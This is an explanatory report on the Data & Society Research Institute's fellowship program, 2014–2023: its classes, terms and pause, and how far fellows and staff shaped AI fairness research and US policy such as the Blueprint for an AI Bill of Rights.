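# The Data &amp; Society fellowship and its alumni's influence on AI ethics

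## What was the fellowship, and what remains of it?

Data & Society Research Institute is a nonprofit in New York that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, automation and AI. The researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013 with help from a Microsoft gift. Its researchers take a sociotechnical approach, which means they study and judge a technology and the people, rules and institutions around it as one system. From 2014 to 2023, the institute ran a fellowship that each year brought in a class of outsiders to spend part of the week on their own projects. The fellows were at first a mix of academics, journalists, lawyers, artists, organizers and technology employees, and later only academics. A number of them now work in AI ethics, the study of how people should build, use and govern AI. The program has been paused since the last class left.

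### Fellows, affiliates, advisors and former staff

Accounts of the people around Data & Society often merge groups that the institute lists separately in its directory, *Our Network*. The institute appointed fellows to yearly classes, usually part-time and for ten months. Affiliates are outside collaborators who may write a report with the institute, run a workshop or take part in its events. Advisors counsel the leadership on matters such as strategy, donors and policy work, and a separate Scholars Council comments on research in progress. The institute lists past employees and postdoctoral scholars under the heading "Alumni", apart from its past fellows, so a "Data & Society alum" may never have held a fellowship.

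Some people have moved between Data & Society's fellows, staff and affiliates. Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer, was a fellow in the first two classes and is now an affiliate. Alice Marwick, a media scholar, was a fellow in 2016–17 and later became the institute's director of research. Madeleine Clare Elish, who now leads evaluations for a responsible-development team at Google DeepMind, was an employee who ran the institute's AI on the Ground program. She is now an affiliate but was never a fellow. Of the 70 affiliates in the institute's most recent directory, the Spanish-language *Nuestra red*, 17 had been fellows.

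The same directory lists Alexander Macgillivray, a deputy US chief technology officer in the Biden administration, as an advisor. He was never a fellow, so his time in the White House is not evidence of the fellowship's influence.

### How a fellowship worked

The call for the 2017–18 class, *Fellows Program* (2016), shows the program in its settled form. Data & Society sought 8 to 12 people for a term from September 1 to June 30. Each would work in its Manhattan loft either one day a week, for $12,500 over the term, or two days a week, for $25,000. Fellows could also draw up to $5,000 for project costs.

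Two days a week over ten months is about 86 days, so the fellowship paid about $290 a day. Most fellows would have needed another income, and the institute expected them to have one. A year or two later, it told applicants that its current fellows were running businesses, teaching, writing professionally or holding two appointments at once. This makes the fellowship's influence harder to trace, because a paper or news story from a fellowship year could have come as much from the fellow's main job as from the institute.

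Applicants proposed a project in about 1,000 words and sent work samples and the names of three references. Staff, fellows or advisors interviewed those who passed the first round. A project could be a white paper, an op-ed, an event, a piece of code or an art installation, among other things, but it had to be public-facing. The institute discouraged anyone who wanted to spend "a year in focused, independent research" from applying. Fellows joined or led a monthly reading group, came to a weekly networking hour, and agreed the rest of their involvement with the staff. Together with the postdoctoral scholars and in-house researchers, they formed a group of about 35. The institute could not help with visas, so in practice the places went to people who could already work in the United States and get to Manhattan every week.

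The terms had been much looser at the start. For the class that began in 2015, Data & Society (2014) negotiated stipends, benefits and project money case by case, depending on how much it could raise. A typical fellowship was nominally full-time for a year and renewable, though the institute also welcomed part-time fellows who could commit every Thursday. It came with about $30,000 in support. Some fellows asked for a stipend, while others wanted research assistants or money for events. The later terms, $25,000 plus $5,000 in project costs, came to about the same total, but applicants knew them in advance and the institute asked for at most two days a week.

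### From twelve fellows to two

The institute first advertised the program in December 2013. It wanted an "eclectic network" of researchers, entrepreneurs, activists, journalists, "geeks" and others, according to Data & Society's *Fellows Application* (2013). The 12 fellows named in the Data & Society announcement of the first class fit that description. Bonnie Tijerina, a librarian, planned to help libraries protect their users' privacy. Gideon Lichfield, an editor at the news site Quartz, planned to try fiction about imagined futures as a way to report on data and society. Tim Hwang, a partner in a firm that combined law with technology consulting, set out to find general principles for policymakers dealing with "intelligent systems" in areas such as finance, warfare and medicine.

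Data & Society announced a second class the following year, also with 12 members. One was Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who studied how to stop machine-learning systems from copying prejudiced decisions. Her subject belongs to algorithmic fairness, the field that defines, measures and tries to reduce discrimination by automated decisions. Natasha Singer, a technology reporter at The New York Times, planned a taxonomy of the data that schools and education companies collect about children. Angèle Christin, a sociologist, planned to compare how algorithms change the daily work of judges and journalists. All of these descriptions come from announcements written before the fellows had done the work.

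The third class had seven fellows and four residents. The residents included two artists and a recent law graduate who would help criminal defendants get access to the source code of forensic software. Data & Society announced eight members for the fourth class (2017–18), the bottom of the range in the call. Each of the first four classes included someone from Microsoft. Data & Society listed seven people in the fifth class, including a restaurant workers' organizer, a Legal Aid attorney and Chancey Fleet, who taught technology to blind and low-vision readers at the New York Public Library.

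In total, 46 people held the 50 places in the five classes, because four of them held two each. Levy, the human rights researcher Mark Latonero and the social scientist Martha Poon stayed on from the first class to the second, and Ingrid Burrington returned in 2016 as an artist-in-residence. These totals include the 2016–17 residents but exclude postdoctoral scholars and the Ford-Mozilla Open Web fellows, whom the institute also hosted and announced separately.

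AI was a smaller part of the early program than its later reputation might suggest. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the first four class announcements, though algorithms and machine learning do, alongside urban data, credit scoring, synthetic biology and the energy used by being online. The phrase first appears in 2018, in the description of Stephanie Dinkins, an artist who worked with communities of color on understanding AI.

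For the 2018–19 class, the institute divided its fellowships into four categories, which its founder circulated in an email, *Data & Society Call for 2018-2019 Fellows* (boyd, 2017). Arts and culture fellows would question common stories about technology, and technical fellows would examine the social side of a research question in computer or data science. "Organizational bridging" fellows would come from a company, public body or other organization with a question to explore, and take the answer back to their employer. The fourth category was for university faculty, who had to contribute to research already under way at the institute. Professors, including Friedler, had held fellowships before, but boyd wrote in her covering note that this time the institute was taking them "intentionally". All fellows now had to commit to two days a week.

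Bridging fellows had a mandate from their employer and a duty to report back, which made the category the closest the program came to a built-in channel of influence, but it did not last. In November 2018 the institute still planned to include bridging and arts fellows in its sixth class, and in Data & Society's *Faculty Fellow* (2018) it promised a separate call for them in January. Instead, Data & Society paused the application cycle in 2019. It said it wanted to redesign the program with help from past fellows and be "more intentional about program structure", and it did not mention money. Two or three faculty fellows would still come that September.

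Data & Society (2019) appointed three fellows: Dan Bouk, a historian of how insurers and governments turned people into numbers; Michele Gilman, a law professor who wrote about data privacy and poverty; and Anita Say Chan, who studied feminist data collectives in Latin America. The institute was still open to classes that mixed academics with people from other fields. In Data & Society's *Call for 2020-2021 Faculty Fellows* (2019), it told people outside universities to expect other calls "going into 2020". But the class that Data & Society (2020) announced the next June consisted of two professors, Meredith D. Clark and Shaka McGlotten, and the calls for the two classes after that were for faculty only. Whether or not the institute intended it, the redesign left the program without librarians, reporters or company lawyers.

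From 2021 the fellowship also had a set theme, race and technology. Sareeta Amrute, an anthropologist who had directed the institute's research since January 2019, conceived and ran it. According to Data & Society's *Announcing Our Next Director of Research, Search for 2022-24 Role* (2021), she aimed to bring in more scholars who investigate how technology contributes to racism. She also wanted them to show how Black, Brown and Indigenous communities can help people question and improve technology. The call for these places, Data & Society's *Call for 2020-2021 Faculty Fellows*, was for a term that began in September 2021, despite its title. Because it was the first winter of the pandemic, the call dropped the earlier requirement to be in the Manhattan loft. It was also the first to require every fellow to produce something for the institute, such as a report, a primer, a video series or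 an event with a blog post.

The institute had advertised two places but appointed three fellows, Chaz Arnett, Tamara K. Nopper and Murali Shanmugavelan, who discuss their year in a recorded conversation that Data & Society published. For 2022–23 the theme became "Race, Tech, and the State", and Data & Society (2022) named two fellows. Lindsey D. Cameron of the Wharton School would study race and gender in gig work. Christina N. Harrington of Carnegie Mellon University would study how older African Americans use voice technology and where speech recognition fails them. Going by these descriptions, neither project had much to do with the state.

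| Class | Places | Kind of place |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 12 | Researchers and practitioners |
| 2015–16 | 12 | Researchers and practitioners |
| 2016–17 | 11 | Fellows and residents |
| 2017–18 | 8 | Researchers and practitioners |
| 2018–19 | 7 | Arts, bridging, technical, faculty |
| 2019–20 | 3 | Faculty |
| 2020–21 | 2 | Faculty |
| 2021–22 | 3 | Faculty: race and technology |
| 2022–23 | 2 | Faculty: race, technology and the state |

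The table has nine rows, and the institute also counts nine cohorts in its directory. Yet it called the 2022–23 class its eighth, both in the June 2022 announcement and in the call for applicants, which the Social Science Research Council's *Job Opportunity* reproduces. A year earlier, it had correctly called the 2021–22 class its eighth. The institute has not explained the error, but most likely someone reused the old text without changing the number. In all, 56 people held 60 places, and only ten of those places came after the 2019 pause.

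### After the last class

Cameron and Harrington had no successors. The institute says that the program is "currently on pause" while it considers how best to serve its network, and it gives no date for a return. One of its recent job postings is titled as a postdoctoral position on AI-enabled scams but contains the full text of the race and technology call, including a December 2020 deadline, so it is weak evidence that the fellowship is returning. Data & Society has also treated postdoctoral positions as separate from the fellowship. In its call for the 2017–18 class, it told applicants that postdoctoral scholars belonged to the research team and not to the fellows class.

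The affiliates program carries on some of what the fellowship did. The institute already had affiliates in 2016, so it did not create the program to replace the fellowship, but the program has kept growing. Data & Society (2023) announced eleven new affiliates in May 2023, shortly before the last fellows finished, and another eleven that December (Data & Society, 2023). Nine more joined in March 2025, when Data & Society (2025) tied their work to its own research on labor, AI, trust online and climate. Ten more joined that October (Data & Society, 2025).

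Affiliates may join funded research projects, speak at events, share their work in monthly forums and use the institute's Slack chat workspace. The announcements mention no stipend, fixed days or project that an affiliate must finish. Anyone who met the conditions could apply for a fellowship, but an affiliate needs a nomination from a current staff member and approval from senior leadership, who review the status every year. Data & Society's *Past Advisors and Affiliates* lists people whose terms have ended.

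A system of nominations favors people the staff already know, and the 2025 intake partly fits this pattern. At least four of the nineteen were former employees, including Amrute. None had been a fellow. But the range of occupations is closer to that of the early classes than to that of the last ones. The group includes a television writer, a labor attorney, a historian of computing and Sara Ziff, a former model who founded an organization for workers' rights in the fashion industry.

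The institute works with government through the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a peer-learning group it leads for researchers, practitioners and officials. The group does some of the work once meant for the bridging fellows, but its members do not take on a year-long project at the institute.

The closest thing to a fellowship today is a much smaller residency that Data & Society runs with the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank for economic policy. Roosevelt Institute (2026) opened applications in July for three residents, who receive $3,000 and serve from September 2026 to February 2027. The format comes from the Roosevelt Institute, which had already run similar residencies on Social Security, the Federal Reserve and housing. The subject is how public policy should shape investment in generative AI, including how to limit market concentration and keep AI spending from crowding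 out other industries. In October Roosevelt Institute (2026) named the residents as Advait Arun, who works on capital markets at the Center for Public Enterprise; Danica Yu, a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation; and Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute. They are to write short policy papers and discuss them at a public event.

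## What did its members contribute to research on AI and platforms?

A fellow's later success does not show that the fellowship caused it, because Data & Society chose people who already had a record in their subjects, and most of them kept another job during their year. Three questions help separate influence from association. The first is whether the person did the work during or after their time at the institute. The second is whether a text or an act, such as a joint paper or a shared grant, connects the work to the institute. The third and hardest is whether the person would probably have done the work anyway, which can only be estimated.

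### Who wrote "Fairness and Abstraction"

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that fairness belongs to a whole social or legal system, such as criminal justice, and that a model is only one part of it. They criticized most research on algorithmic fairness for treating it as a property of a model, which researchers could check by comparing inputs with outputs, and called this an "abstraction error". They presented the paper in January 2019 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now called FAccT), a main venue for AI ethics research.

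All five authors had some connection to Data & Society, though only one of them had been a fellow.

| Author | Employer in January 2019 | Tie to the institute by then | Later tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Selbst | Data & Society | Postdoctoral scholar | Affiliate |
| danah boyd | Microsoft Research and Data & Society | Founder | Advisor |
| Sorelle Friedler | Haverford College | Fellow, 2015–16; shared grant | Affiliate |
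| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | University of Utah | Shared grant | Board member from 2022 |
| Janet Vertesi | Princeton University | Advisor | Advisor |

Data & Society lists Vertesi as an advisor in its *Annual Report 2017–2018* and in *Meet Our Advisors* (2024). It appointed Venkatasubramanian to its board more than three years after the paper came out (Data & Society, 2022), so his seat has no bearing on it.

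The grant is better evidence. Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Awarded NSF Grant* describes a $953,432 National Science Foundation grant that Haverford shared with the University of Utah and Data & Society. The announcement is undated but mentions a paper due at a 2016 conference, so the award probably came in the year Friedler's fellowship ended. The 2019 paper's acknowledgments list three awards from the foundation, which are probably this grant divided among the three partners. They also list Luminate, a philanthropic organization. Its support may have come through the two-year, $850,000 grant to the institute for work on accountable algorithms described in Luminate's *Why We Invested*. Those thanked for comments include Karen Levy, a former fellow, and Madeleine Clare Elish, then on the institute's staff.

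### Five traps in one courtroom

Selbst and colleagues explained five mistakes, which they called traps, using the example of a tool that scores each defendant's risk of missing court before trial. The judge sees the score and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

Designers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system whose fairness they care about. They might guarantee that a tool recommends detention at similar rates for Black and white defendants, but a judge decides who goes to jail. For example, the tool might recommend detaining 20 out of 100 defendants in each group. If the judge follows every recommendation for Black defendants but overrules half of those for white defendants, she detains 20 Black people and 10 white people. The guarantee about the tool still holds, but it doesn't make detention rates equal.

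The authors had reason to think that judges respond unevenly. They cited the economist Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider risk assessments. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes one of her results. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than urban and suburban defendants to be in jail before trial. The gap then shrank and eventually reversed, partly because rural areas responded more strongly to the law.

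The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool into a setting it does not fit. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages this habit because predicting who will miss court and who will default on a loan can look like the same classification problem. But a method for making hiring fairer relies on assumptions about hiring that may not hold in court. Even two court districts may have different concerns about fairness. Standard techniques can adapt a model to new data, but they treat a change of setting as a change in the statistics, which the authors thought left out far too much.

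The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. The paper's example was COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The news organization ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed between racial groups, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was equally accurate for each group. Both can be right. Take two groups of 100 defendants, and suppose that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would miss court. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of those people, and 60 percent of everyone it flags would in fact miss court. But it also flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who would have turned up, or 40 percent, and only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 percent.

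These measures conflict mathematically, but mathematics alone can't settle which should take priority. Selbst and colleagues argued that the choice depends on the setting. A hiring filter that lets through a weak candidate leads to an extra interview, whereas a false alarm from the pretrial tool can keep someone in jail. They also raised a deeper objection, that fairness in law is partly about procedure. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, even though firing the same person for a lawful reason has the same outcome. A county could account for this by giving defense lawyers a formal chance to challenge a score, which no fairness formula provides.

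The ripple effect trap is forgetting that the tool will change the court around it. Judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire about how many of their friends the police have arrested. A county may adopt the tool to release more people and then elect a government that uses it to detain them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* summarizes a study which found that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they began using a risk tool but relied on it less later on. The study concerned sentencing rather than pretrial decisions, but it shows the kind of change the trap describes, and a test in the tool's first months would have missed it.

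The remaining trap is solutionism, or failing to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. The county could release everyone charged with a nonviolent offense by default. Selbst and colleagues advised designers to work through the traps in reverse, so that they ask whether to build the tool before writing any code. Where the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, designers would go on to the other four traps.

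The paper presents no new data, and much of its theory is old. Its remedies come from science and technology studies, a field that had examined how people and machines shape each other since the 1980s. The paper acknowledges that scholars had criticized an earlier wave of AI on similar grounds in the 1990s, and that others had begun to criticize fairness research in the same way. The general argument would probably have reached computer scientists without Data & Society, but the institute contributed more to the list of five named traps. In boyd and Doyuran's *A Sociology of Dragons* (2025), boyd recalls that she and "a group of peers" mapped the traps together, and every member of that group had links to the institute.

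### How researchers use and dispute it

Researchers still use the paper's vocabulary. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for methods that reduce bias in AI, covering each method's definition of fairness, technical constraints and use cases. Selbst and colleagues had similarly urged researchers to state the intended uses and limits of their code. *BiMi Sheets* concedes that documentation does not "solve" the portability trap, because someone still has to study the particular decision.

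Other work shares the paper's concerns but doesn't show that the paper influenced it. During a 30-month trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019, judges saw a pretrial risk score in some cases and not in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's records to simulate judges with different biases and measures how much the estimated effect of the scores changes. This treats the judge as part of the system being studied, but researchers who run trials have reasons to do that regardless of the paper.

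De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) offer the most useful correction in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They accept the five traps but point out that every large organization depends on abstraction, as software does, since a caseworker and a data scientist can only cooperate if each leaves out most of what they know. To find the omissions that do damage, they look for missing information at three levels of the setting around an algorithm, namely its daily operation, the organization and the wider institutions.

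De Troya and colleagues tried this on the documents with which the Dutch public employment agency invited bids for a system to match jobseekers with work. The tender covered privacy and security at length, but it set no standard for how well the matching should work, gave jobseekers no way to complain through the system, and did not mention anti-discrimination law. Nobody had built the system yet, so any harm from these omissions is a prediction. The disagreement with the 2019 paper is smaller than it first looks, because Selbst and colleagues had conceded that including every person and institution would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and had recommended adding at least one social element to the model. They gave little guidance on how to choose that element, and De Troya and colleagues offer a procedure.

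*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) rejects the blunter objection that precise definitions of fairness leave little to debate. It answers researchers who say they lack the social knowledge that nobody would accept a paper without experiments just because its author did not know how to run them. The example of groups A and B is a better answer because it does not depend on anyone's sense of duty. It shows that measures can conflict even when each is precise. But the objection has a practical side, because a court that uses a tool must settle on some threshold. Selbst and colleagues encouraged even researchers who work far from any courtroom to model how people act, or at least to state the limits of their results clearly.

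### What the fellowship changed for Friedler

The papers that Selbst and colleagues criticize include one from 2015 that two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, wrote with three other researchers. The five turned a guideline from US employment law into a formula. Under the guideline, regulators take it as a warning sign if an employer selects people from one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer who hires 50 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants falls short, because 30 is 60 percent of 50. The researchers also proposed altering the training data so that a model could not reproduce such a gap.

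The 2019 paper says it is wrong to treat the 80 percent threshold as the whole of the law. A gap in selection rates only begins the legal argument. The employer can then show that its test is necessary for the job, and the plaintiff can reply that a less discriminatory test would work as well. The paper also counts the 2015 method among those that treat fairness as a module engineers can attach to any model.

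Friedler changed her approach while she had ties to the institute, and the joint grant and joint paper are clear traces of that connection. The evidence that she would not have changed without the fellowship is weaker. She had published the 2015 paper before her fellowship began that September, and Data & Society announced her as someone already trying to formalize fairness "across disciplines". Venkatasubramanian made the same change without a fellowship, although he shared the grant. Friedler already had her subject, and the institute more plausibly gave her a lawyer and social scientists to work with.

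She co-founded the FAccT conference, according to the *About Us* page of a research project she belongs to. The conference first met in 2018, after her fellowship, so the fellowship could have contributed to it. But it grew out of an annual workshop on the same subject that began in 2014, before she became a fellow, and Venkatasubramanian, who was also a founding member, was never a fellow. Without a record that ties the founding to the institute, the link between them counts only as an association.

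### Truck drivers, journalists and judges

Karen Levy had already done her best-known fieldwork when she became a fellow. Her dissertation was about electronic monitoring in the US trucking industry, where companies had begun to track drivers who had long worked with little supervision. *The Contexts of Control* (2015) appeared during her first fellowship but came from this earlier research. It examines systems that send a truck's location and the driver's behavior to a dispatcher in real time. Dispatchers could now rate drivers on new measures and dispute what they said about the road or their own tiredness. Companies also brought the data into drivers' relations with coworkers and families, which added social pressure to the pressure from managers.

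Levy's work with Solon Barocas is easier to credit to the fellowship. Data & Society's listing of their 2016 Harvard Business Review article on "refractive surveillance" identifies her as a fellow. The term means using data about one group to control another, as when a shop tracks its customers and uses the results to set its employees' hours. The idea builds on the trucking research but is new, and Barocas, who studied algorithmic fairness, was an affiliate of the institute.

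Angèle Christin also brought earlier research to her fellowship: a dissertation on audience measurement in American and French web journalism and, before that, an ethnography of sentencing in a French courthouse. She planned to use the fellowship to compare judges with journalists, and published the comparison in 2017 as *Algorithms in Practice*.

Christin used observation and interviews to study what people did with algorithms at work, rather than what the designers intended. She looked at newsrooms, which had software that showed how many people were reading each article, and courts, which had risk scores. In both she found a gap between a tool's intended and actual effects, which she called "decoupling". Journalists and legal professionals both protected their own judgment by dragging their feet, gaming the numbers or openly criticizing the tools. A study of this kind can show how people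 resist an algorithm, but not in how many courts or newsrooms they do so.

Of the fellows' projects discussed here, Christin's is the easiest to trace. Her comparison of courts and newsrooms appears in both the announcement of her fellowship and her published article. Selbst and colleagues, including Friedler, a fellow in the same class as Christin, cite the article beside Stevenson's study as evidence that judges do not consistently follow risk scores. Their framing trap depends on this fact. Christin would surely have gone on studying courts and newsrooms without the institute, but she might not have compared them or found computer scientists to read the result.

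### Manipulation and ride-hailing

Other members worked in platform studies, which examines how online platforms govern, rank and profit from what people do on them. Alice Marwick came to the institute in 2016 from Fordham University, where she directed a communication research center. When Data & Society introduced her, it cited her book *Status Update*, about how people seek status online, but did not name a project for her fellowship. In May 2017, before her fellowship year ended, the institute published *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online*, which she wrote with Becca Lewis, a researcher there.

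Marwick and Lewis described how far-right groups and other online subcultures got their ideas into the news, a practice they called "attention hacking". Participants spread memes, ran automated accounts and fed stories to journalists and bloggers. The groups often disagreed with each other but shared these tactics. Marwick and Lewis argued that the tactics worked because newsrooms depended on social media and audience figures, and so rewarded whatever was new and sensational. Their report does not measure how many people changed their minds as a result.

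Marwick's work is stronger evidence of the fellowship's influence than Levy's trucking study. She did it during her fellowship, with a colleague from the institute, on a subject fairly far from that of her book. It also became part of a larger program, the Media Manipulation Initiative, which by May 2018 had produced three reports and a paper and held closed-door meetings with other organizations, according to Data & Society. Marwick already studied social media and might have begun studying the far right after the 2016 election anyway, as many scholars did. Without the fellowship, though, she would have been less likely to have a ready-made team and publisher.

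Alex Rosenblat's research on Uber drivers is often mentioned alongside the fellows' work, but she did it as an employee of Data & Society, so it reflects the organization's influence rather than the fellowship's. She and Luke Stark spent nine months studying drivers' experiences, partly through online driver forums. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), they concluded that Uber had considerable indirect control over people it described as independent entrepreneurs. The company knew far more than the drivers did about fares and demand, and it controlled what each driver could see in the app. Rosenblat later worked with Julia Ticona and Alexandra Mateescu on *Beyond Disruption*, a report based on interviews with more than 100 ride-hailing and domestic workers, and published her book *Uberland* in October 2018.

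Staff and fellows worked together on one study of Uber, *Discriminating Tastes*, which the institute published in October 2016. Rosenblat wrote it with Barocas and two members of the first class of fellows, Levy and Tim Hwang. They studied the star ratings that passengers give to drivers. US law generally forbids an employer to dismiss someone because customers dislike their race. If some passengers give lower ratings to drivers of a particular race, a company that drops drivers with low ratings may do much the same thing without intending to. The authors did not have Uber's ratings data, so they could describe how bias might enter the system but not how often it did.

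## How far did the network reach into government, journalism and industry?

Three people with ties to Data & Society led or helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the Biden administration's main statement of how automated systems should treat the public. The blueprint came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Only one of the three, Sorelle Friedler, had been a fellow.

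### Who wrote the Blueprint

Friedler co-wrote the document as OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy. Her fellowship had ended six years earlier, but she had since shared a grant and co-written a paper with people at the institute.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who shared the same grant, joined OSTP in 2021 as assistant director for science and justice, according to CCC Blog's *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article for His Role* (2023). He stayed for 15 months and was another co-author of the Blueprint. Data & Society announced that he had joined its board on October 19, 2022, fifteen days after OSTP published the Blueprint, so he was not a board member when he wrote it.

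Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, had more authority than either of them. She was OSTP's deputy director for science and society and for a time its acting director, and she led the work on the Blueprint. According to Data & Society's *Alondra Nelson*, she sat on the institute's board from 2016 until she joined the administration in 2021, and she is now an advisor. Board members oversee the institute's strategy and finances and do not conduct its research, so her seat is better evidence of her closeness to the institute than of where her ideas came from. In October 2021, she and Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, called for an AI bill of rights in *Wired*. The project therefore began with the office's leaders and would probably have gone ahead even if Friedler had never held a fellowship.

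### Where its ideas came from

OSTP set out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should control data about them. They should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them. They should also be able to opt out in favor of a human, where appropriate, and reach someone who can fix a mistake. The principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Hine and Floridi (2023) contrasted this broad scope with the European Union's struggle at the time to define AI for its own law.

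Some of the detailed advice resembles the authors' earlier research. OSTP warned about proxies, information that stands in for a trait such as race. A bank might remove race from its loan model but keep each applicant's zip code, which in a segregated city reveals much the same thing. OSTP advised developers to look for correlations between demographic traits and the rest of their data, and to remove any proxies or at least limit their weight.

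Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) had proposed a similar check in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They tried to predict the protected trait from all the other information in a dataset. If the prediction worked well, a model trained on the data could discriminate without ever seeing the trait. This is the paper on the 80 percent guideline that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian themselves later criticized. It first appeared in December 2014, nine months before Friedler's fellowship began, so the fellowship can't explain the resemblance. Lawyers had also worried about proxies long before computer scientists did.

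A second passage concerns software used to decide where police patrol. Suppose two neighborhoods each have ten crimes a week, but old records show 11 crimes in the first and ten in the second. The software sends officers to the first, where they record ten more. The totals are now 21 and ten, so it sends them there again. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used a mathematical model to prove why this happens in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it unless the data going into the system is also corrected. Venkatasubramanian also co-authored that paper.

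OSTP described the same loop in the Blueprint but cited other people's work for it. One of its two references is a 2021 investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, whose reporters included Surya Mattu, a fellow in the same class as Friedler. The Blueprint also contains a milder version of Selbst and colleagues' warning about the solutionism trap. OSTP wanted testing to leave open the possibility of not deploying a system, while Selbst and colleagues had wanted designers to consider that possibility before building anything.

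The most direct link to the institute is an endnote to OSTP's recommendation that organizations publish assessments of how their algorithms affect people. The endnote lists four proposals for designing these assessments. One is *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 Data & Society report whose five authors included Madeleine Clare Elish. Another is an article by Andrew Selbst, a former postdoctoral scholar at the institute. The other two came from the Brookings Institution and the AI Now Institute. This is good evidence that OSTP knew the institute's work, but it is evidence of the research staff's influence, not the fellowship's.

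The principles had many other sources. In *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy traced them to a 1973 federal report on computer records, whose rules on handling personal information had already shaped privacy laws around the world. It also cited a 2019 recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and an order on federal use of AI that President Trump had signed in December 2020.

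*Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the announcement Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer published with the document, described a year of consultation with hundreds of people. OSTP met Data & Society, but also Google, Meta, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Chamber of Commerce. The artist Stephanie Dinkins, a fellow in 2018–19, responded with her studio to a request for information about biometric technology, as did Uber and Palantir. With so many contributors, it is hard to credit any one of them with a principle as general as "you should not face discrimination by algorithms".

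### What became of it

OSTP stated at the front of the Blueprint that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and that neither agencies nor the public had to comply with it. Its effect therefore depended on whether others put its contents into documents with more force.

CCC Blog reported that President Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity repeated the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word. The order told federal agencies to protect the public from such discrimination. Data & Society describes the Blueprint as a "cornerstone" of Biden's larger order on AI that October, but the organization is not a neutral judge, since Nelson is an advisor and Venkatasubramanian sits on its board.

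President Trump revoked both orders, along with many others, on January 20, 2025, according to *Executive Order 14148*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The Blueprint had no legal force, so he didn't need to revoke it. The White House took it off its website, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. In *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, the Conference Board, a business research group, judged that such documents were "likely no longer operative". The copy that remains online is in an archive of the Biden White House, labeled as historical material.

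Some of the practices outlasted the Blueprint. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. Those duties overlap with the Blueprint, but they come more directly from a memo the same office issued under Biden in 2024.

The Blueprint's wording has lasted longer in the states. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* credits it with a "profound influence" on state and local rules. That claim is hard to test in general, but easier to test for a single law. In the Blueprint, OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of race, sex and other protected traits. Colorado's 2024 AI law defines it as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" people because of a similar list of traits.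 The wording is similar enough that the drafters probably knew the Blueprint or a text that had borrowed from it.

The Trump administration has since opposed state laws of this kind. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules, as TechRepublic's *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives* reported. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, aimed at replacing differing state laws with a single national framework. He cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination to illustrate his objection to those laws.

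### A fellow in the AI office and a fellow in Congress

Mark Latonero, a fellow in the first two classes, also went to OSTP. During his second year he led the institute's initiative on data, development and human rights. In 2018 the institute published his report *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which argued for human rights as a basis for AI policy. Data & Society's *Past Members* lists him as a former affiliate at the National AI Initiative Office, the part of OSTP that Congress created to coordinate federal work on AI, but gives no dates or duties. The job fits his research well, but without a document or decision to compare with his earlier work, this is only an association.

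Mutale Nkonde's case is better documented. When she became a fellow in 2018, she was an education consultant and activist who wanted to give congressional staff research on how algorithms harm communities of color. During her fellowship, she founded a series of Capitol Hill briefings to do this, according to Data & Society's *Mutale Nkonde*.

In April 2019, Representative Yvette Clarke and Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission to make large companies assess their automated decision systems. A company would have to describe a system's design, training data and purpose, weigh its costs, benefits and risks, and reasonably address any problems it found. The commission would settle the details, including how much description was enough and when a company had to consult outsiders.

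Accounts of Nkonde's contribution differ. In Data & Society's *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* (2019), colleagues wrote a week after the bill's introduction that she was "among those who briefed" Clarke. Her institute profile describes her as part of the team that introduced the bill. Oxford Internet Institute's *Mutale Nkonde* credits AI for the People, the organization she runs, with leading the campaign for the bill's introduction. The first account is the safest to rely on, because her colleagues wrote it at the time and had no reason to understate her role. None of the three accounts identifies a clause she wrote.

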